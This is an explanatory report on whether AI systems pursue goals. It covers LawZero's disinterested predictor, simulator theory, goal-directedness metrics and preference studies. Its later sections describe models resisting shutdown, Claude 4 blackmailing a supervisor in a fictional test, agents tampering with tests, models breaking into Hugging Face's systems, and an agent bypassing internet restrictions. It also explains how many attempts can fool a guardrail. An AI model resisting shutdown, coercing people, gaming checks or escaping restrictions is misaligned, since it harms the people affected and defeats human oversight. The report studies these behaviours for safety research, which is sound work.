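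Training uses a fixed set of data and never scores an answer by what happens after somebody reads it. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and his colleagues argue that more computing power would make it safer, because each question has one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights, and more computation brings the answer closer to it. Questions with an impossible premise are an exception, because any probability is equally correct. A hidden agent could use that freedom, so the guardrail should reject such questions. Self-fulfilling forecasts can also have more than one correct answer, as in the bank example. For these, they borrow the idea behind the counterfactual oracle and ask for the probability assuming the answer has no influence on the world.

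### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this approach. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial philanthropic funding at $40 million. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin". LawZero's main publication of the year came out in July. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

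The predictor is called "disinterested" because it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions of the network by comparing how well they do after release, since that would favour a version that made the world easier to predict. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

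In simplified notation, their main result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random starting settings could produce can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

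The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together. Suppose a plot has 20 steps, and a random predictor would wrongly approve each step one time in ten. If these errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would approve the whole plot. But they may not be independent, because a single false belief, such as that a certain valve is shut, could affect all 20 estimates. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. However, predictors that are good at anything are also extremely rare among random ones, and training finds them anyway. C stays small only if whatever makes a predictor dangerous doesn't also make it more accurate.

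The safety case covers the risk that the predictor has hidden aims. It excludes errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, and the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor. It also specifies what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The case is therefore an argument for a design. Building the system is a separate project, for which Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million in September, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

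### Language models as simulators

Predictors of text already exist. In *Simulators* (2022), a writer who uses the name janus compares them to the laws of physics, which govern both a person swimming across a river and a rock sinking in it, but aren't aimed at either outcome. Similarly, a language model can write a story in which a detective and a murderer scheme against each other. janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. The characters may have goals, but the model will continue the story just as readily if both fail.

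Even if predicting text well counts as a goal, janus sees no reason to expect the model to acquire instrumental goals from it, such as making text more predictable or staying switched on. During next-token prediction, the network learns from text that already exists. Its outputs never affect its later inputs, so training can't strengthen behaviour for its effects on the world. This first stage of training therefore already provides much of the disinterest that LawZero wants, although the network learns to predict what people write rather than what is true.

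Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate a similar view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A model that writes private notes could record an object at the start. In their view, a chatbot similarly never commits to one character. It maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and what it writes next narrows the range.

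Shanahan and his co-authors apply this to the Bing chatbot, which in 2023 reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On their account, the chatbot was playing a character, not revealing a hidden self. Its training text is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that turn on their makers, so a threatening conversation tends to call up such a character. This isn't very reassuring because, as they note, a character that can send email or use a bank account can cost its victims real money.

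Reinforcement learning undermines janus's argument because it scores text the model itself generated. For example, if the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, training may make the model more likely both to fix programs and to tamper with tests. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models without such training, and wrote that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down in models that have it.

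*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it, so that using a chatbot is roughly like talking to a character in a story. The paper leaves open whether the network also has sources of agency outside that character. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that later training usually adjusts only the Assistant's words, so the network no longer learns about all characters in the same way. It also found that models become better at distinguishing text they are producing as the Assistant from text they are only reading. A neutral simulator would not particularly need to make that distinction.

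So the simulator view describes a model well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Before that training, any apparent aim changes with the prompt, so the model has no goals of its own. The Assistant is meant to be the same character in millions of conversations, so an aim that becomes part of it can last. Whether the aim belongs to the character or to the network matters little to a user it harms, but it matters to developers, because changing the character might remove the character's own aims but could leave the network's in place.

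### Turning a predictor into an agent

A scaffold can make even a completely disinterested predictor part of an agent by repeatedly prompting it to predict what an expert with a certain goal would do next. The prompt supplies the goal, the scaffold provides the means of acting, and the record of earlier results serves as memory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, perhaps unintentionally, and add that the usual instrumental goals might then reappear.

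They reply that people can inspect a loop like this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system in which separate, auditable code handles all actions, and a guardrail withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, since withholding it can also do harm. An engineer can read the goal in the code, change it, or delete the loop, which is considerably better than having a goal spread across billions of unlabelled parameters.

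But people can leave out the guardrail, and a loop that tries many plans may find one that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 300 different harmful plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The guardrail therefore has to work on plans that a capable system has, in effect, selected to fool it. This is why Bengio and his co-authors want it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and to use extra computation on doubtful cases.

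### Does good prediction need a goal?

A predictor can't consider every theory, so it has to search for good ones. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher has to guess where to look next and can never be sure that none are left. Gwern expects agents to be better than tools at making choices such as what to look at and how long to think. If training a strong predictor means training a good searcher, it may also produce a system that pursues goals.

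The target of a search need not lie in the outside world. Scientist AI would search for better explanations of a fixed set of data, and buying more computers would not count as an explanation. Choosing experiments is the hardest case, because science needs new data. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that the system propose the experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, and that people decide which to carry out. To discourage proposals that tamper with the source of the data, the system would treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

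A subtler worry is that training might produce a planner with its own aim inside the network, even though nobody rewarded one. Bengio and his co-authors reply that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer and so get less weight. Ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. But the data describe many people who make plans, so an accurate predictor needs a good model of planning anyway, and adding an aim to that model might take few extra bits.

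In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add another defence against a hidden planner. Scientist AI can explain its estimates in ordinary language, and it assigns a probability to each statement. Such a planner would have to reveal itself in these explanations or keep making errors that fit its plan, and training penalises errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still contain beliefs it can't put into words.

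The theorems about agents don't settle this, because they derive a world model from competence at goals, without showing that a world model produces such competence. There is no good experiment yet either. When Bengio and his co-authors made their proposal in 2025, researchers had tried the methods for sampling theories only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. Developers could test a larger Scientist AI for signs of planning that its task doesn't require, but they would have to know what to look for.

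### If others build agents anyway

Building a safe predictor in one laboratory does not stop another from building an unsafe agent. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to keep favouring more autonomous systems, so they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' agents. A first version could be an existing language model further trained to explain risks. It would be available sooner but might keep the human-like drives they want to avoid.

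Developers would have to accept a guardrail that sometimes blocks profitable actions, and it would have to be capable enough to check their agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio's plan to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The Canadian and German contributions, worth more than C$310 million together, are a step toward funding this. The most capable agents most need a guardrail, but it will be least reliable with them until it reaches that scale.

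Bengio and his co-authors accept that no technical design can solve this problem alone, and also call for regulation and international treaties. They suggest that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, and that Scientist AI could help find out whether a safe one is possible. In that case, Scientist AI would be a step towards building agents as well as an alternative to them.

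## Measuring whether a system pursues goals

A developer trying to build a predictor without goals needs a way to check whether the finished system has any. People who use AI agents need one too, because a model working hard on its assigned task and a model with its own goal can look alike for a long time. Researchers have proposed several testable definitions of goal pursuit and have run experiments on puzzle-playing networks and language models.

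### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and ask what such an agent would do. In his view, we may say that a system has goals if saying so helps us predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly.

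A thermostat is a borderline case. Both "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heat" and "it tries to keep the room near the setting" predict its behavior well, and neither is much simpler. For a chess program, the intentional stance is clearly better. An opponent can often guess its next move by asking what would help it win, while working through its code by hand would take years. A language model repairing software is also much easier to predict from that aim than from billions of unlabelled numbers. But the aim that best predicts the model's behavior changes with the prompt, so the stance usually identifies the goal of one conversation rather than a goal of the model.

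Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. If an agent and a device seemed equally likely beforehand, then after watching the system act,

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that goal-pursuing systems, on a weighted average, would have taken the observed actions. D is the same for devices, which follow a rule from input to output.

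They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world heads for a balloon by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. A device chooses its move using only its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. Their figures give these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
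| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route still counts as the work of an agent because that balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there by accident.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The odds favour "device" by about a trillion to one if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but favour "agent" even more strongly if they may change goals. The result therefore depends on which possibilities the observer includes. This dependence is manageable for a thermostat, where the two descriptions are about equally simple and the odds should stay near even. A chess program would be classified as an agent even if it never looked ahead. Orseau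 and colleagues make this point about the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's numbers. For a language model, the observer would have to consider every task a user might set, as well as the aim of simply continuing the text plausibly.

### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were widened. Watching the rock would never reveal that the fit is an accident, but widening the pipe would. The definition is similar to the rough test that the lawn sprinkler failed and the route planner passed, but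 more formal.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing right would then work only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knew about the ice and wanted the cheese would choose left. The mouse has to know about the ice because an agent can't adapt to a change it has no way to learn about.

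A finished thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Likewise, they say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent on its own but is one when combined with its training process.

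Some chess programs pass this test and others fail. If an engineer edits the rules so that knights move differently, a program that searches through future positions will change its play. A network that reacts to each position with fixed numbers will play as before until someone retrains it. A language model's numbers are also fixed after training, but people can describe a change in the prompt. If a user explains that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, a good model will stop using it for backups. The models that worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games adapted without such an explanation. A thermostat can't be an agent by this test, but a current language model can be one within a single task.

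### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal than if we guess at random. In simplified notation, the score is

max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(a) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, a is the action it takes, n is the number of actions available, and E averages over what the system actually does. The prediction p_β(a) comes from an imagined agent that favours actions leading to the goal. β sets how reliably this agent picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and at infinity it always picks the best. We use whichever β best predicts the real system, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

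Take a mouse that sees the cheese and can go towards it or away from it. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then also 80%, and using natural logarithms,

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

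A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating also scores 0.69 per decision. A chess program can score much higher. If a position has 30 legal moves and only one is best, choosing it adds log 30, or 3.4. The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, and decisions with more options can provide more evidence. The maximum score is lower for easy goals. When the researchers widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, even a perfect policy scored lower, because more policies would have reached the target anyway.

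It is hard to choose what to measure in a language model. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a model on the text it outputs would reveal very little. An outcome outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, is more informative. But a low score would show only that the model isn't pursuing that outcome, and it might be pursuing another that nobody thought to measure. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but hard in an office.

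### Planning in a network without a planner

A network that plans and a network with many good habits may behave identically, so researchers have to look inside to tell them apart. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

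Their network learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it a memory and three rounds of internal computation per move, but no world model or search procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its moves.

They began with linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes predicted far better from the network's internal activity than from the board alone. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

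The arrows also changed in ways that look like search. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first drew a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted plans kept improving.

To test whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's code for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its code for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, with the result for random codes of similar size in brackets.

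| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The network went on to solve the puzzle by the new route, so the edits had changed the rest of its plan as well. This is much better evidence of planning than good play, because the theorems about competent agents allow for a system that has all the necessary information in a lookup table and never plans. The network also adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a game, so it passes a version of the test by Kenton and colleagues even though its weights were fixed.

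The result makes it more plausible that training can produce a planner nobody designed, which is one of the worries about Scientist AI. However, this network was rewarded for solving puzzles, while Scientist AI would be rewarded only for accurate predictions. The network was also unusually convenient to study, because its internal layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general network would learn to plan in a general environment.

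### How hard a model works on its task

Language models get their goals from the prompt, and they may pursue them half-heartedly. A bad result can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it didn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

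For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as its measuring skill allows. To estimate what each model's abilities allowed, the researchers tested it on the parts of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests.

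The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so measuring a block several times helped. Some tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest versions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.

Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of a full score. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

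The models ranked similarly across tasks, and also in a separate test where a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

None of these models reasoned at length before acting, and the study is too old to show how current ones would score. It also measures only effort towards the assigned goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A low score could therefore mean that a model has no strong aim, or that training gave it a different one.

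In a later experiment, a model sometimes picked up an object it did not need for its task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the exit slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key.

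It seems more likely that the model went for the key out of habit than that it wanted the key. Keys nearly always matter in the games and stories it learned from, so going for them is usually useful, though it wasn't here. Scores that compare behaviour with a goal can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can moving the key to new mazes, since the model would follow it in either case. A better test would be to tell the model clearly that the key is worthless and see whether it goes for the key less often.

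### What models choose

Researchers have also looked for goals by asking models to choose between possible events. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of such events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event the model would prefer, repeating each question several times in both orders.

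If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can describe its choices. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The researchers could therefore give each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, and predict the probability that a model chooses x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

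where Φ turns a difference into a probability using the normal curve. If x is worth one unit more than y on average and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. These values described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot. The models only answered questions about such changes, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show present-day models actively resisting them.

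Their checks on wording included translation, rephrasing and unrelated text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) thought this was too narrow, because models normally make such choices while doing another task. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task.

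The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across settings. For instance, saving lives stayed above receiving money. The correlation between rankings in different settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

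For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A headline about this preference would therefore depend on which setting the reporter had read about. Trhlik and colleagues don't settle whether the model's preferences themselves change or whether it is predicting what readers of each kind of text expect.

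Even a stable ranking may affect only a model's answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They worked out each model's ranking, which predicted 94% of its choices between new pairs of outcomes. They then asked for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. The outcome was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low.

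Judges who couldn't see the promises compared the texts in pairs:

| Comparison | How often the first won | Model–task pairs with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better and that the judges noticed when they did. The models also don't seem to have simply ignored the promised outcome, because when winning would fund something plainly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no sponsor. So outcomes can affect the quality of a model's work, at least when they are the kind developers probably trained it to avoid. The finer rankings had no detectable effect.

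Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose, rather than only asking for opinions. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

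In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The scores imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over one with no uncomfortable truth in it about one time in seven. The models almost always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure" and suggest that training goals don't easily explain it. Another possible explanation is that the text a model was already most likely to write is the easiest for it to produce. The preference would then be a steady tendency to choose, which doesn't require a goal. Several models also had a strong bias towards either the first or the second option, which the researchers had to correct for before they could see the other preferences.

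### When the task conflicts with being shut down

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and researchers have tested directly whether AI models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence. In the largest study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

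Those models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them to accept the shutdown. When the researchers instructed them in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

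A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suggests that the models had misunderstood what people wanted. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A system trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that. This is the best evidence in Thorstad's review against a survival instinct, at least in this task.

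Training may also be part of the explanation, along with unclear instructions. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for finishing, and may seldom reward it for stopping halfway. That could leave the model with a habit of continuing despite obstacles, which a firm enough instruction would override. Grok 4's results fit this explanation about as well as they fit a misunderstanding. Comparing versions of the same model with different amounts of such training would help distinguish the two explanations.

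The models in the maths study did no harm by carrying on. In a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down, along with damaging personal information about him. The model tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown. Misreading an instruction can't easily explain this. The role-play account might, since the emails read like the start of a familiar kind of story, but a model that acted the same way on real emails would still do damage.

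Thorstad thinks the maths study is weak evidence for catastrophic risk. It covers a single task with nothing at stake, and he traces most of the problem to Grok 4. That seems to understate the problem with the other two models, because people who use AI agents won't always remember to say that shutdown comes first. But he is right that the study doesn't show what a model would do if continuing the task would cause a catastrophe.

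Thorstad makes a similar point about a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the future in which it stays on will reliably act to prevent shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A model could similarly prefer to finish its task but still stop when asked, if its training taught it to care about the request.

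### Given goals, preferences and own goals

There is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal that people give them. The edits to the Sokoban network show that a plan steers its behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's eight-day software project shows that a model can keep working on a long task. The block-building scores from 2025 show that a model can have an ability without applying it, but they aren't evidence that models can't pursue goals.

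The evidence for stable preferences is moderate, and its strength depends on how broadly the term is defined. The broad order of a model's choices stays the same when the setting changes, but the exact trade-offs don't. The evidence that models dislike tedious tasks is more convincing than most of their rankings of world events, because the models had to do the work they chose. Preferring some tasks to others is still very different from pursuing a project in secret.

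There is only weak evidence that AI systems have goals of their own, meaning goals they would keep across users and instructions and pursue unasked. A single case of resisting shutdown can't establish such a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent has a goal for next week and can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A model trying to finish its maths problems will therefore look as if it is trying to stay on. Changing the instructions can distinguish a goal of the model's own from a step towards its task, because the model's own goal should survive the change. In the maths study, the resistance mostly didn't. Claude 4's use of the supervisor's secrets is harder to dismiss, but one fictional scenario can't show that the aim would last from one user to the next.

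Good behaviour in such tests doesn't prove that a model has no other aims. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system might behave well, or fail a test, because doing so served a goal the test wasn't measuring. Reading a system's plan from its network would be more reliable, but this worked in Sokoban partly because the researchers knew what a plan would look like.

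## What deployed systems have shown

Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler made their forecasts between 2012 and 2019. Companies have since sold general AI systems to the public, and some have caused trouble, so there is now a record to compare with the forecasts.

### From answering to acting

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was close to the tool Karnofsky had described. It wrote an answer, and the user decided what to do with it. Within months, programmers were connecting language models to software that let them act, but the early agents were unreliable. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a shop that Anthropic let one of its models run. The model sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Although it had no body, it also promised to wait by the shop in a navy blue blazer and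 a red tie.

Agents were improving quickly, though. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a human professional. The length of the tasks that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that pace continued, agents in December 2026 would handle tasks eight times as long as in March 2025.

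Personal agents for the general public became popular in September 2026. Meta's Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI announced its own agents, Dots, at the end of that month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after limiting them to a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

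Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own computer in the cloud and can work on a goal around the clock. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes an early tester who had not sent a publication an invoice. The Dot noticed this, prepared the invoice and submitted it once the tester approved. Nobody had asked for the invoice, so the Dot suggested the goal as well as carrying out the action. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks through the user's apps for useful things to do, but OpenAI says that in this mode it can only read. Karnofsky's distinction between working out an action and taking it is here a permission setting inside an agent.

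### How much agents do unaided

OpenAI has published figures on how much of its own research staff's work agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives more of the company's results by type of work, and the spread is wide:

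| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some of the improvement since March may come from a change in the tasks researchers give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If people learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

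A 46% success rate also leaves plenty for people to do. If failures were independent and nobody stepped in, a project of five such tasks in a row would succeed only about 2% of the time. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

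The best ideas still came mostly from people. The researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was his or her own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

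### Agents that went beyond the task

When an agent does something nobody wanted, it may have a goal of its own. A useful first check is whether the action helped with its assigned task. If it did, the agent may only have been overzealous.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing them on cyberattack problems, with their usual tendency to refuse such work reduced. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, their task was to score as well as possible, and they treated everything in the way of a higher score as a problem to solve. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to headlines about "rogue" models and attributed the break-in to "faulty reward functions" on a task that people had set. Because the break-in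 was a means to a higher score, it looks like overzealous pursuit of a goal the models were given.

Khlaaf's explanation fits an incident on 20 September less well. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that a research model in training had to identify information about a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its searches returned nothing relevant, it got around the restrictions and queried a public chatbot on the live internet, still looking for the answer it was supposed to find. OpenAI said that the reward had correctly penalised this behaviour, so a faulty reward on this task can't explain it. The model may have learned the habit on other tasks, or it may have been trying things out, which is how reinforcement learning finds new behaviour.

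OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out.

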